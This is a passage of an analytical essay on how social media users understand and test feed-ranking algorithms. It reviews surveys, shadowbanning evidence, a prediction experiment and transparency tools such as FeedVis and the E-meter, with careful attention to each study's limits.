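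In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a related idea, the illusion of explanatory depth. People in their studies rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after writing out how the devices worked than they had before. A user who says that TikTok "just knows" what she likes might lose confidence if she had to explain how it finds a video that none of her friends has seen.

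Chung's data fit the fluency explanation. The more platforms people used daily, the further their self-ratings exceeded their measured awareness, and platform use accounted for a meaningful share of the link between age and overconfidence. But she surveyed people only once, so she can't tell whether the platform use or the overconfidence came first. Confident people may be more willing to try new platforms. Or people who are comfortable with technology may both use more platforms and rate themselves highly, in which case using fewer platforms wouldn't lower their self-ratings.

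In a single survey, the effect of age is also hard to separate from the effect of growing up with feeds, because today's 20-year-olds, unlike today's 70-year-olds, grew up with them. Chung would need to follow the same people for years to see whether their confidence falls as they get older, and run an experiment that changed how much people used their feeds to test whether familiarity causes confidence.

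### Knowledge, cynicism and action

Many researchers hope that people who understand feeds will use them more critically. In 2021, Chung and Wihbey asked respondents how likely they were to act when they saw misinformation, for example by posting a warning, sharing a rebuttal or reporting the post to the platform. In all four countries, people who knew more about algorithms said they were more likely to act. In Nieman Lab's *Want to fight misinformation?* (2024), Chung argued that teaching people how algorithms work could therefore be a promising alternative to fact-checking and content moderation.

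The strength of the link is hard to judge. The published coefficient is 2.93 for the United States and 0.07 for South Korea. If the American figure meant that each correct answer moved people 2.93 points along the five-point scale of intentions, two more correct answers would put anyone past the end of the scale. Differences between countries also don't follow the pattern found within them. Mexicans scored lower than Americans on knowledge but were much more willing to act, averaging 3.58 out of 5 compared with 2.82.

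Four years later, Chung asked the young Americans in her 2025 survey the same questions about misinformation and got the opposite result. Those who were more aware of algorithms were less likely to say they would correct it. The correlation was −0.23, so awareness accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's intentions. More aware respondents also trusted what they saw on social media less, with a correlation of −0.40.

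She also reports that more aware respondents were less willing to seek out opposing views, but the evidence is weaker. The simple correlation was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, and there was no significant link in an ordinary regression. The link appeared only in a path model, a set of equations that estimates several links at once. In that model, people who knew more about algorithms thought that social media showed them a narrower range of views, and those who thought so were less inclined to look for other perspectives there.

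Chung proposes that these results reflect "algorithmic cynicism", a feeling that resisting the algorithm is pointless. She modelled the idea on privacy research, which found that people who worry about their data may still do little to protect it because they feel powerless. She didn't measure cynicism, though, and other explanations also fit. Someone who thinks a feed rewards arguments may leave a false post unanswered to avoid spreading it, rather than because they have given up. That decision might even be wise on X, where replies add to a post's score. Others may look for opposing views in newspapers because they don't trust social media to supply them. Chung herself suggests encouraging young people to look beyond social media.

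The two surveys differ in too many ways to show why their results conflict. Chung and Wihbey questioned adults of all ages in 2021 and tested them on facts about two platforms. In 2025, Chung questioned only people under 26, recruited them through Prolific and asked how much they agreed with general statements. Attitudes may have become more negative in between, young people may differ from older people, or a quiz and an agreement scale may identify different people as knowledgeable. Ren and Jiang's results are closer to those of 2021, since the more aware of their Chinese respondents did more to counteract algorithmic filtering, but changing one's own feed is different from correcting a stranger in public.

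All these surveys relied on self-reports, and Chung's two asked only what people intended to do. *Being literate, behaving literate?* (2026) examines the link between algorithm literacy and behaviour among German adolescents, using a mobile diary as well as focus groups and a representative survey. Diaries can record what teenagers do on their phones soon after they do it, so they are better evidence of behaviour than statements of intent. But they can't show whether the teenagers would have behaved differently with less knowledge.

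It is hard to draw lessons for teaching from these surveys, mainly because the researchers did not assign people to learn how feeds work. People who had learned it on their own probably differed from the rest in other ways, such as how closely they followed the news. In an invented example, half of 1,000 people follow the news closely. Of these 500, 80% know how feeds work and 60% correct misinformation. Of the other 500, 30% know how feeds work and 20% correct misinformation. Within each half, knowing how feeds work makes no difference to whether people correct misinformation. Yet across all 1,000, 49% of those who know how feeds work correct misinformation, compared with 29% of those who don't.

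A survey of these 1,000 people would find that 49% of those who know how feeds work correct misinformation, compared with 29% of those who don't. Lessons would not lead any more of them to correct it, because only an interest in the news does that, even though the gap would look like a strong case for lessons. A negative correlation can arise in the same way. If people who dislike social media read more about how it works and also comment less, those who know more will correct less, even though knowledge hasn't discouraged anyone.

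Causation may also run the other way, since people who often report false posts might learn about feeds by doing so. Statistical controls can remove the influence of factors a researcher has measured, such as age or education, but not of unmeasured ones. Chung makes the same point about her 2025 survey, which was exploratory and not preregistered.

Knowledge from a lesson may affect people differently from knowledge gained through experience. A user who has spent months trying to get rid of wedding videos learns how feeds work and how little control she has at the same time, whereas a teacher could explain the mechanism together with the settings that change it. To find out what an explanation does, researchers have to give it to a randomly chosen group and not to others, as they have done with short explanations for adults. Chung's 2026 results suggest that they should then test people's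 knowledge as well as ask them how well they understand the feed, because an explanation that only made people more confident would look like a success in self-ratings.

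## How well users' beliefs match the mechanism: comparisons and prediction experiments

A user who says "likes decide what I see" may mean that her own likes matter, that everyone's likes matter, or that only likes matter. Public evidence about ranking systems supports the first two claims and contradicts the third. The table compares six common beliefs with what companies have published and what researchers have measured.

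| Belief | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed shows everything | A chronological feed of followed accounts comes close | Ranked feeds leave out most of the posts they could show | Why a particular post is missing |
| Likes decide | Likes affect the ranking | Likes alone settle the order | How much a like counts on feeds other than X's |
| The phone listens | Posts sometimes match recent conversations | Nothing directly, though companies don't list overheard speech among their signals | Whether any app has used it secretly |
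| The platform hides certain people | Companies reduce the reach of some posts and accounts | Most suspicions of an account-wide ban on Reddit | How often identity or politics affects reach |
| One can train the feed | Feeds respond to what users do | Users are fully in charge | Which actions work, and for how long |
| The feed knows me | Ranking systems build profiles from behaviour | The profile matches what a person values | How good the predictions are for any one person |

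Users who think a ranked feed shows everything are wrong. X, for instance, picks 35 posts from a few thousand candidates. The same belief would be nearly right about a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. Some apps offer both kinds of feed, so whether the belief is right depends on which one the user is viewing.

The belief that likes decide what a feed shows exaggerates their role. Under X's August 2026 weights, a reply added ten times as much to a post's score as an equally probable like. On TikTok, the 2025 audit with paired bots found that watching had the strongest effect.

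The belief that phones listen is harder to settle. Companies describe signals such as watching, liking and following, and Felaco adds language and location settings for TikTok, but nobody can prove from such lists that no app uses the microphone. Even if no phone listened, users would still notice striking matches between their conversations and their feeds. Suppose a user sees 200 posts a day, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching something unusual the user said that day. Coincidence alone would then produce a match on about 4% of days, or 14 days a year. People also talk about things they have searched for or watched, and the ranking system can use those searches and views to choose posts on the same subject.

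Users can change what a feed shows them. The TikTok bots given an interest in gaming got mostly gaming videos. But "training" suggests that users control what the feed learns, and they often can't tell what they have taught it. In the design workshops for *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, 21 people with anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder couldn't clearly connect what they did with how their feeds changed or how they felt afterwards. Felaco cites research in which TikTok users who felt they had influenced the algorithm were more satisfied with it, though the satisfaction may have come first.

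X's feed "knows" a user in the sense that its profile reflects what the user tends to do, but the study of 715 American users suggests that this can be far from what the user values. A model can correctly predict that a man will reply to an infuriating post without predicting that he would rather not have seen it.

### Shadowbanning: suspicions and denials

Users who believe that a platform hides certain people often call this shadowbanning. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) defines it as limiting some users' visibility without their knowledge. The term originally meant hiding everything a person posts from everyone else without the person noticing, but it now also covers showing the posts to fewer people. The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning* explains that platforms usually deny the practice by referring to the older sense, although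 most admit to reducing the visibility of some content. Instagram may therefore be truthful when it denies shadowbanning a creator, even if she is right that it has stopped recommending her videos.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2020 that "Shadowbanning is not a thing", as *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* reports. But Instagram had already admitted to shadowbanning, in the newer sense of the word, when it apologised to pole dancers in 2019 for wrongly demoting hashtags they used, as Are (2026) recounts in *‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency*. It has since published guidelines on what it won't recommend to people who don't follow an account, including pictures of people in see-through clothing. Since 2023, users have been able to check whether their own posts break these rules. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, names YouTube and Facebook as the companies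 that have most clearly acknowledged reducing what they call "borderline content".

Kelley Cotter interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and studied their online discussions for *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, whose title repeats Mosseri's words. She describes "black box gaslighting", in which a company uses its authority on its own algorithm to make users doubt what they know and to weaken credible criticism. The pole dancers are a good example, because they had noticed a real restriction but could not prove it until Instagram relented. But a truthful denial can also make users doubt themselves, so their self-doubt doesn't show that the company lied. Cotter argues that a platform's account is only partial too, which is a reason to check the claims of both users and platforms.

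Companies sometimes respond to complaints about a system's outcomes by describing its inputs. In June 2020 four Black creators sued YouTube, alleging that its algorithms discriminated against them. Cotter (2020), in *Critical Algorithmic Literacy*, quotes the response of Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive: "It's not like our systems understand race". This could be true even if the creators were right about the outcome. If white viewers seldom click on videos by Black creators, a system that learns from clicks will recommend those videos to fewer people, even if it has no data on race.

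### Checking the suspicions

Reddit uses shadowbans in the older sense, and it is one of the few platforms where users can find out for certain whether they have one. Anyone who posts to the forum r/ShadowBan gets an automatic reply saying whether Reddit has shadowbanned their account. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted 94,173 such posts by 52,539 users over about a decade. Only 3.4% of the posts came from shadowbanned accounts, so nearly all the suspicions were false.

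That figure overstates how often people were wrong. Some may have posted out of curiosity, and the count covers only bans on whole accounts. Reddit also removes single posts without telling the users who wrote them. A user who correctly suspected that a post had been removed would still count as mistaken if their account had not been banned. When Suchow and colleagues surveyed 500 people who had recently posted to the forum, 10.6% gave a removed post as their reason for posting.

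The most common reason, given by 16%, was that their posts and comments had drawn less engagement than they expected. This is sensible evidence, but it is weak, because ordinary posts often fail too. Suppose that Reddit has shadowbanned 1% of accounts, that all of these get almost no response, and that 20% of other accounts are going through an equally bad spell. The probability that a user with almost no response is shadowbanned is

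0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 4.8%

In this example, anyone who took silence as proof of a shadowban would be wrong 19 times out of 20, even though every shadowbanned user gets silence. The result depends heavily on how common shadowbans are. Suchow and colleagues note that a company can change users' estimate of how common they are by announcing or denying that it uses them. A false denial would also lead shadowbanned users to drop a correct suspicion.

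Le Merrer and colleagues tested Twitter's explanation that visibility limits were sometimes bugs. They collected more than 2.5 million profiles and found that random bugs were statistically unlikely to have produced the pattern of restrictions. Restricted accounts tended to cluster among users who interacted with one another. This counts against the company's explanation but doesn't establish a motive, since a spam filter would also catch accounts that interact. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024), a later study of Twitter, found evidence consistent with the algorithm altering visibility but couldn't establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

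It is harder to tell whether TikTok hides political content, because there is no automatic reply to check. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) followed 67 accounts on opposing sides of three American and international disputes in April 2026. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour, for a total of 556,946 observations. When they treated each observation as independent, one side of the Israel/Palestine dispute seemed to reach more people per follower, with a *p*-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶. A *p*-value is the probability of finding a gap at least this large if there were really no difference, so the evidence looked overwhelming.

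The apparent evidence for a gap came from treating each hourly view count as a separate observation, even though a video's count at noon is almost the same as its count at eleven. When Ibrahim and Girmay gave each account a single value, the gap disappeared. To check the two methods, they shuffled the accounts between sides at random, which removed any real effect. The hourly method still found a "significant" gap 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the account method.

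Their result is limited evidence of fairness because, with only 25 accounts on Israel/Palestine and 31 on Donald Trump, they could rule out only large differences. The data are consistent with a gap in which a randomly chosen account from one side would reach more people per follower than one from the other about three times in four. The study also can't show whether TikTok demoted a particular account or post. It does show that even a careful person with half a million observations could easily conclude that suppression had occurred when it hadn't.

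Most users have far less evidence. Ibrahim and Girmay cite a representative American survey in which 44% of those who thought they had been shadowbanned pointed to a drop in engagement, and 42% had looked for their posts from a second account. Checking from a second account is a good way to detect the older kind of ban, because a hidden post will be missing. It is much worse for detecting reduced reach, because two accounts get different feeds anyway. A creator can therefore be right that Instagram demotes some accounts without having any good reason to think hers is one of them.

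### Whether a useful theory has to be accurate

If this creator stops posting about politics because she believes Instagram demotes political posts, some researchers would first ask whether she is right, and others would first ask whether her theory helps her.

Suchow and colleagues treat false suspicions as errors that a platform should try to reduce. They note that people who believe a platform is biased against their group may avoid certain subjects, so a mistaken belief can limit what they say much as a real restriction would. Such errors can also be very hard to discover. A creator who stops posting about politics because she thinks the platform suppresses it will never see a political post of hers do well, so she won't get the evidence that could change her mind. Other errors may waste time and effort. MacDonald (2023), in *How It Actually Works*, describes the knowledge of YouTube's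 self-styled algorithm experts as largely speculative, so creators who follow their advice may change what they make for no benefit.

Defenders of folk theories can reply that caution is reasonable when one mistake does more harm than the other. If a pole dancer would lose a few viewers by avoiding a suspect hashtag, but could lose a month's bookings by using a demoted one, she may do well to avoid the hashtag even if her suspicion is probably wrong. They can also ask who decides what counts as an error. In *Critical Algorithmic Literacy*, Cotter argues that companies keep this authority for themselves by withholding information about their algorithms. Researchers who accepted only what a company confirmed would have had to count the pole dancers as wrong until Instagram apologised. Felaco goes further and says that users' ideas about algorithms "are not misconceptions" but the fullest understanding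 they can form from their own experience. This shows that the ideas are reasonable, though they may still be false.

The case for folk theories is that people can know how to do something without being able to state the facts behind it. Cotter (2022), in *Practical knowledge of algorithms*, takes this distinction between "know how" and "know that" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. She studied BreadTube, a loose network of left-wing YouTube creators and their audiences, through 20 interviews and the community's online discussions. Members believed that YouTube's algorithm rewarded rivalry and conflict, which clashed with their commitment to solidarity.

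In response, some of the better-known creators promoted smaller ones, even though they expected it to hurt their own channels. One said that he lost subscribers over many of the videos in which he interviewed lesser-known people. Another mentions a small channel in every video, and turns the recommendation into a spooky sketch so that viewers won't skip it. Cotter argues that this makes sense as practical knowledge, even if someone who cared only about views would consider it a poor strategy, because members have worked out how to live with the algorithm in a way that fits their values and keeps the community together. A test of facts about YouTube would not measure this kind of knowledge.

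A critic could accept all of that and still ask whether the tactic works. BreadTubers also hoped to make left-wing videos as a whole more visible. They knew that YouTube recommends videos based on shared viewing patterns, and reasoned that links between channels would lead viewers from one to the next. That prediction could be wrong. If the sketch sends nobody to the small channel, it may still express solidarity, but it doesn't redistribute views. Cotter notes that some members may support smaller creators mainly to stay in line with the community, so the practice's popularity is little evidence that it achieves its goal.

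The right standard for judging a belief depends on how someone uses it. The creators who sued YouTube needed an accurate claim, because they were accusing a company of discrimination. A woman who wants fewer wedding videos needs only a habit that works and evidence that it does. Feeling in control isn't enough evidence, because the feed may have improved by coincidence. Predictive accuracy is a stricter standard than a feeling of control but a looser one than a full account of the mechanism. It measures how often a person correctly predicts what the ranking system will do, whether or not they are right about how it works.

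### An experiment with 25 ranking rules

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, measured how accurately people could predict how feeds behave. They avoided the problem of secrecy by building the feeds themselves, so they knew exactly how each one ranked its posts. They recruited 1,250 Americans through two websites for paid studies and randomly assigned each person to one of 25 ranking rules, about 50 people per rule.

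The posts were political ones from people's home feeds on X, shown with their text, date, likes, replies, retweets and views. The experiment had three main stages:

1. **Exposure.** Participants studied a feed of 12 posts for at least a minute. Six were posts that the rule ranked very high and six were posts that it ranked very low, with a banner between them. They could add more posts if they wished. Nobody told them the rule.
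2. **Training.** They saw ten pairs of new posts, chose which one the rule would rank higher, and learned after each choice whether they were right.
3. **Prediction.** They judged 30 more pairs without feedback, and earned ten cents for each correct answer beyond the 15 they could expect from guessing.

Afterwards they described in their own words how they thought the feed worked.

Popowski and colleagues predicted that people would do well only if a rule met three conditions. They based the conditions on the steps of forming a mental model, which are noticing what matters, combining it into one idea and applying that idea.

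- **Available** means that the idea behind the rule comes easily to mind. Ranking by likes is available, because the numbers appear on every post and people expect them to matter. Ranking by the number of first-person pronouns, such as "I" and "we", is not. A computer can count them with ease, but hardly anyone would think to look.
- **Compact** means that the rule amounts to a single idea. Ranking by writing quality is compact. One of the other rules put well-written posts first if they had more likes than the median post, and badly written posts first if they had fewer. People can recognise both likes and good writing, but this combination doesn't form one idea.
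- **Aligned** means that the person and the algorithm apply the idea alike. Ranking by date is aligned, since both will agree on which post is newer. Ranking by how caring a post is was not, because the software that rated the posts made too many mistakes on political ones. A participant could guess the idea correctly and still disagree with the software about which posts were caring.

Five of the 25 rules met all three conditions. They ranked posts by likes, date, severe toxicity, writing quality and how factual a post appeared. Participants predicted these correctly 85% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the other 20 rules and 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 79.6% for the hardest of the five and 61.6% for the easiest of the other 20. Meeting only one or two of the conditions didn't detectably improve accuracy.

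How complicated a rule was for the computer mattered much less. When a large language model rated posts for writing quality, participants could predict the results because they had their own sense of good writing, even though nobody could follow the model's process step by step. They did little better than chance on a simple rule that ranked posts by the share of their punctuation that was commas. This suggests that a company could make a sophisticated feed fairly predictable if it reliably ranked posts by one familiar idea.

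The gap between the groups was clear partly because of how the researchers chose the rules. They picked rules that clearly met or failed each condition, and they admit that some were contrived. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants did better than expected on a rule that divided likes by views, which the researchers had classed as failing one condition. The researchers attributed this to other patterns in the posts, and accuracy fell when they used posts without those patterns. They left the rule out of the final experiment, partly because two features might be few enough to count as compact. That decision was defensible, but it excluded a borderline case, and real feeds may contain many such cases.

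### Good predictions from wrong theories

Participants often predicted well without knowing the rule. Popowski and colleagues compared each written description with the real rule and found a strong or complete match for only 133 of the 1,250 people. Of these, 125 had seen one of the five predictable rules. The paper reports this as 61% of that group, but five rules with about 50 people each make about 250, so 125 is roughly half. The other half had a weak match or none, even though the group predicted with 85% accuracy on average.

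They could do this because the signals were correlated. In the feed ranked by likes, the post with more likes in each pair also had more replies, retweets and views, so someone who thought the feed ranked posts by replies would have got every answer right. In the feed ranked by writing quality, the better-written post was also the less toxic one in 85% of pairs. A participant who believed the feed ranked toxic posts lower could score as well as the average person in the predictable group.

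A person who consistently applies a wrong rule will still predict correctly whenever that rule agrees with the real one. Sometimes the two agreed by luck. One participant put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, although the real rule combined likes, retweets and views. Two others scored almost perfectly by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old, but their feed ranked posts by the number of first-person pronouns.

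These participants predicted accurately without understanding the mechanism, much as people with the valve theory of the thermostat often make good decisions about their heating. A wrong theory that predicts well for someone reading a feed can still fail when they use it to promote their own posts. Suppose a woman believes that replies decide the order of a feed that is actually ranked by likes. She will predict the order well as long as posts with many replies also have many likes. But if she asks ten friends to reply to her post and none of them likes it, the post won't move.

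Participants with completely wrong theories averaged 55%, so most had not found a wrong theory that happened to predict well. They mostly relied on what they already believed about social media. Among those whose feeds ignored engagement, 44% still thought it mattered, and 19% wrongly thought the time of posting did. They held these beliefs even after seeing the ranked feed and getting ten rounds of feedback. This may help explain why studies of so many platforms find theories about likes. People can see likes, have heard that they matter, and will often find that this theory fits what they see in their feeds.

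When feedback contradicted a simple theory, many participants added to it. One started with the date, added engagement after some wrong answers, and then thought politics might play a part. More than 50 participants described such adjustments. They rarely said how the parts fitted together, so almost any result could fit some combination of them. DeVito found that theories with several parts were easier to adapt when a feed changed, but Popowski and colleagues' results suggest that a loose collection of factors is also harder to disprove.

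### What the experiment leaves out

None of the 25 feeds was personalised, so the experiment didn't test how well people predict feeds that are. Everyone assigned to a rule got the same ranking, and nothing they did could change it. A real feed depends on predictions about the individual user, and X makes about sixty of them for each post. Popowski and colleagues expect people to predict such feeds poorly, because few users could combine so many factors into one idea. They also suggest that personalisation might help, since "it picks what I like" is a simple and familiar theory. If a feed did pick what its user liked, that user might predict it well without knowing anything about weights or candidates.

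Participants also had about 20 minutes, whereas people use real feeds for years. Long experience could improve people's predictions, since they might notice signals they missed at first or hear about them from other users. It could equally entrench a wrong theory that works often enough. A company may also change the ranking before anyone has worked it out, and the experiment can't show how people cope with such changes because its rules stayed the same throughout.

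In other respects the task was easier than real life. Every pair contrasted a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, which users of a real app would seldom see. Participants knew from the instructions that the text, engagement and date might matter. All the posts were about politics, which made differences in tone or quality stand out. An accuracy of 85% therefore doesn't mean that people could predict 85% of the choices on a real feed ranked on the same principle, where neighbouring posts may differ only slightly.

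Finally, participants only had to make predictions. They never tried to get a post ranked higher or an unwanted subject removed, which many users want their theories to help them do. Popowski and colleagues propose such tasks for later experiments. A useful test for the woman with the wedding videos would measure whether people who understand a feed are better at changing it.

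## What happens when the feed's workings are made visible

People trying to work out how a feed chooses posts can normally see only the posts it chose. Designers can show them more by adding seams, which are hints in an interface that reveal part of a hidden automated process. Examples include a list of the posts a feed left out and a note under a video that gives a reason for recommending it.

### Comparing a feed with the posts it left out

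FeedVis was an early test of making a feed's workings visible. It showed Facebook users their feeds beside everything their friends had posted. Eslami and colleagues built it for their 2015 study because they knew of no other system that let people compare filtered and unfiltered feeds.

Before the 40 participants used FeedVis, the researchers asked them about an imaginary friend, Sarah, who had shared a post with all her friends. The 25 participants (62.5%) who didn't know that Facebook filtered the feed said the post would appear in their own feeds.

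Participants who knew that Facebook filtered their feed had been on the site for about as long as those who didn't, and had similar numbers of friends, but they used it more actively. The 15 aware participants opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 times for the others, and all of them had used at least one setting to adjust the feed. They may have discovered the filter by using the settings, or looked for the settings because they already knew about the filter. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group were aware. Facebook shows page managers how many people each post reached, and these figures are a seam, a place where the feed's workings show, because large differences between posts suggest a filter.

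Participants then explored four views of their own data, which covered a week at most:

- The content view was the side-by-side comparison of all the friends' posts with those that had reached the feed.
- The friend view sorted friends by how many of their posts had got through. Friends were "rarely shown" (up to 10%), "sometimes shown" (about half) or "mostly shown" (at least 90%).
- A third view let participants move friends between these categories.
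- A fourth view presented ten shown posts and ten hidden ones, picked at random, and let participants switch any that they thought were on the wrong side.

Fifteen of the unaware participants were very surprised at first, and one compared the experience to waking up in *The Matrix*. Eleven found out they had been wrong about particular friends. Most participants who already knew about the filter were not surprised, but some were still annoyed. Across both groups, 19 people were dissatisfied or angry about what they had missed. One found a hidden post by a friend who needed support, and would have replied. Nine thought Facebook should not choose for them.

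Many participants became less critical of the algorithm as they read the posts Facebook had hidden from them. A lot of these were birthday greetings and comments between friends that had nothing to do with the participant. During the session, 21 of the 40 participants came to appreciate the algorithm. This suggests that people may react differently to hearing that a feed is filtered than to seeing what the filter removes, because hearing about the filter doesn't tell them that many hidden posts are dull.

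In the rearranging tasks, participants moved 43% of their friends on average but only 17% of the posts, or three or four out of 20. Eslami and colleagues took the first figure as a sign that Facebook didn't capture how people felt about their friends. One man insisted that his brother belonged in "mostly shown", but he was probably thinking of the relationship, and he might have found many of his brother's hidden posts as dull as anyone else's. People may also have left posts where they were because they had no strong view, so the 17% doesn't measure how often Facebook misjudged them.

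### What participants reported months later

Of the 30 people who answered the researchers' follow-up e-mail, 21 said they now tried to influence what they saw. Thirteen had started using the feed's settings, mostly to sort posts by date. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends. For example, some liked fewer posts because each like might affect the feed, or visited a friend's page to bring that friend's posts back. People who had known about the filter all along reported much the same changes as people who hadn't.

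FeedVis also changed how some people interpreted a lack of response to their posts. One participant felt "less snubbed" because friends might never have seen the post. But the woman who had thought that she wasn't close to her friend stopped using Facebook, because the company hadn't shown her everything or told her what it was doing, and she felt that it had lied to her.

The published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports that 83% of the 30 people who replied, or 25, changed their behaviour, but it also reports that nine did not, so the true count is between 21 and 25. Another ten people didn't reply. If all ten had become less satisfied with the feed, the share who were at least as satisfied as before would fall from 80% to 60%.

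The wording of the e-mail may also have affected the answers. The researchers asked whether people had changed anything because of what they learned in the study, and gave two examples: liking more posts and switching to the "Most Recent" setting. Several people reported exactly these changes. The examples may have reminded them of things they had really done, or suggested an answer that would please the researchers.

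The study also had no control group, and Facebook was changing during it. One reason participants gave for using the site less was that the company kept moving the "Most Recent" setting. Eslami and colleagues call for an experiment with a control group. Researchers could show FeedVis to half of the participants, interview the other half for just as long about their ordinary feeds, and compare what both groups did on Facebook afterwards.

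### More theories or better ones

FeedVis showed people which posts were missing but not why, so they had to come up with reasons themselves. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, the 2016 paper on the ten folk theories, reports that people who saw the seams could quickly develop theories and made plans based on them. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, add that the design helped users come up with several theories and compare them more easily.

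Neither benefit means that the theories became more accurate. Facebook's ranking rules were secret, so the researchers couldn't check the theories against them. The displays could disprove the theory that every post by a friend appears in the feed, but they were much less useful for choosing between the others.

Suppose a woman using FeedVis sees that nine of her brother's last ten posts reached her feed, but only one of a colleague's. She may conclude that Facebook favours people she interacts with. But her brother may also post more photos, get more likes or have joined Facebook more recently, and each of these would support a different theory. She can rule some of them out by looking at more friends. If another friend posts only photos and hardly ever appears, posting photos can't be enough to get someone into her feed. To get much further, she would have to change one thing, such as how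 often she likes the colleague's posts, and watch what happens, but FeedVis gave her only a snapshot of a week or less.

Some of the new theories also gave Facebook a lot of credit. After using the tool, people decided that Facebook had wisely removed whatever wouldn't interest them, according to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios* (2017), a set of notes on a talk by one of the researchers, which the blogger warns are unreliable. This is a reasonable guess about the company's aim, but it doesn't explain how Facebook identifies uninteresting posts, so, like the Eye of Providence Theory, it fits almost any feed.

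In *Embracing Seamfulness and Uncertainty in Designing around Hidden Algorithms*, Eslami and Karahalios (2019) recommend interfaces that prompt people to engage with an algorithm and understand it overall, without necessarily being certain. By that standard, a user who goes from believing that the feed shows everything to having three rival guesses about how it works has made progress. She now knows that the feed is ranked and that her explanations are guesses, even if all three are wrong.

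Motahhare Eslami's doctoral dissertation, *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (Eslamimehdiabadi, 2019), compared levels of transparency about a filter for online reviews. More information about how the filter reached a decision could make the decision easier to understand, but it didn't change whether people agreed with it.

Students in Belgium tried a similar tool for Instagram, called Instawareness. Users log in with their Instagram accounts, and the website shows them which posts the algorithm has moved up or down and which accounts they see more often than others. *The Algorithm Paradox*, the thesis that introduced the tool, describes a covert experiment that compared about 60 students before and after they used it. Because the experiment was covert, students had less reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But answering the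 first set of questions may itself have made them more aware of Instagram's algorithm, and a before-and-after comparison alone can't separate that effect from the tool's. Like FeedVis, Instawareness shows users the results of ranking but leaves them to work out the causes.

### How accurate feedback can unsettle a theory

Springer and Whittaker studied what happens when people can see how a system works. They used the E-meter, a web page that rated how positive or negative a person's writing was, rather than a feed. Participants could check its ratings against their own feelings, and it was simple enough for the researchers to show nearly all of its workings, which nobody could do for a modern feed.

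The E-meter used a list of 600 words, each with a weight learned from short diary entries whose writers had rated their own moods. As a participant wrote, it combined the weights of any listed words in the text and moved a needle between negative and positive. One version showed only the needle, while the other also coloured each word to show how it had affected the rating.

In the first study, 12 students wrote about an emotional experience while thinking aloud. Only half of those who saw just the needle worked out how the system operated. One wondered whether the needle was responding to tone of voice or moving at random. Seeing the colours later cleared up much of this confusion.

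The student whose words gave the paper its title had the opposite experience. After seeing only the needle, this student assumed that the system marked words as positive or negative and calculated a ratio, which was close to the truth. When the colours appeared, the student was no longer sure it was so simple and said that the theory was "falling apart". The feedback was accurate, but apparently the colours of particular words didn't look as the student expected.

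For the second study, Springer and Whittaker recruited 41 people online and randomly assigned them to one version or the other. They measured the gap between each person's rating of their own text and the E-meter's rating of it, and asked how accurate the system was. Among people who saw only the needle, those with larger gaps rated the system as less accurate, with a correlation of −0.90. Among people who saw the colours, the correlation was −0.18, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a group of 18.

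The effect of the colours depended on how closely the E-meter's rating matched the person's own. For someone whose rating matched exactly, the researchers' regression predicts an accuracy score of about 7.0 with the needle alone and 5.6 with the colours. For someone whose rating was three points away, it predicts 1.8 and 3.5. The colours reassured people who thought the system had got them wrong, because they could at least see how it was meant to work, but undermined the confidence of people who thought it had got them right, because they could see mistakes behind the correct rating. One participant had written "I was not thrilled", and saw that the E-meter had counted "thrilled" as very positive.

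Losing confidence was arguably the correct response to such a mistake, because the system did ignore context. People who saw only the needle couldn't tell. Participants who saw the colours formed clearer ideas of how the system worked, even when they thought less of it, so a researcher who measured only trust would have recorded a failure.

In a companion study, *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 100 people used both versions. They expected the more detailed one to perform better, but changed their minds after trying it. *Progressive Disclosure* suggests starting with simple feedback that hides potential errors and offering detail later. This might help a confused newcomer form a first theory. But hiding errors also keeps people confident in a system that doesn't deserve it, so the approach is better suited to a company's interests than to teaching.

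Feeds might produce the same split. A user who can't make sense of her TikTok feed could find a list of her inferred interests reassuring, while a user who believes that TikTok knows him perfectly could be shaken if his list included golf and he had no interest in it. Researchers would have to test this on a feed, because people can't check a ranking as easily as a description of their own mood.

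### Explanations from the platforms

FeedVis and the E-meter were research tools, and few people will use anything like them. Platforms can reach all their users by adding explanations to the feed itself. When TikTok announced a tool to tell users why it had recommended a video, Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* called it a good but limited step, with explanations as narrow as those companies attach to advertisements.

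*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) used automated accounts to check TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. Outsiders can't verify most claims about why a ranking system chose a video, but they can verify claims about what an account they control has done. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account that had never commented on anything.

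Any short note will leave out most of the calculation behind a recommendation, but simplification can't explain why a note would mention a comment that nobody made. The researchers couldn't see how TikTok produced the notes, so it is unclear whether the company drew on faulty records, guessed from other behaviour or used a stock phrase.

They also found that the explanations always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". Such a reason may well be true, but if it appears beside every video, it can't explain why the user got this video instead of another popular one. The audit came out in 2024, and Mosnar and colleagues have found that results about TikTok go out of date quickly, so the explanations may have improved since.

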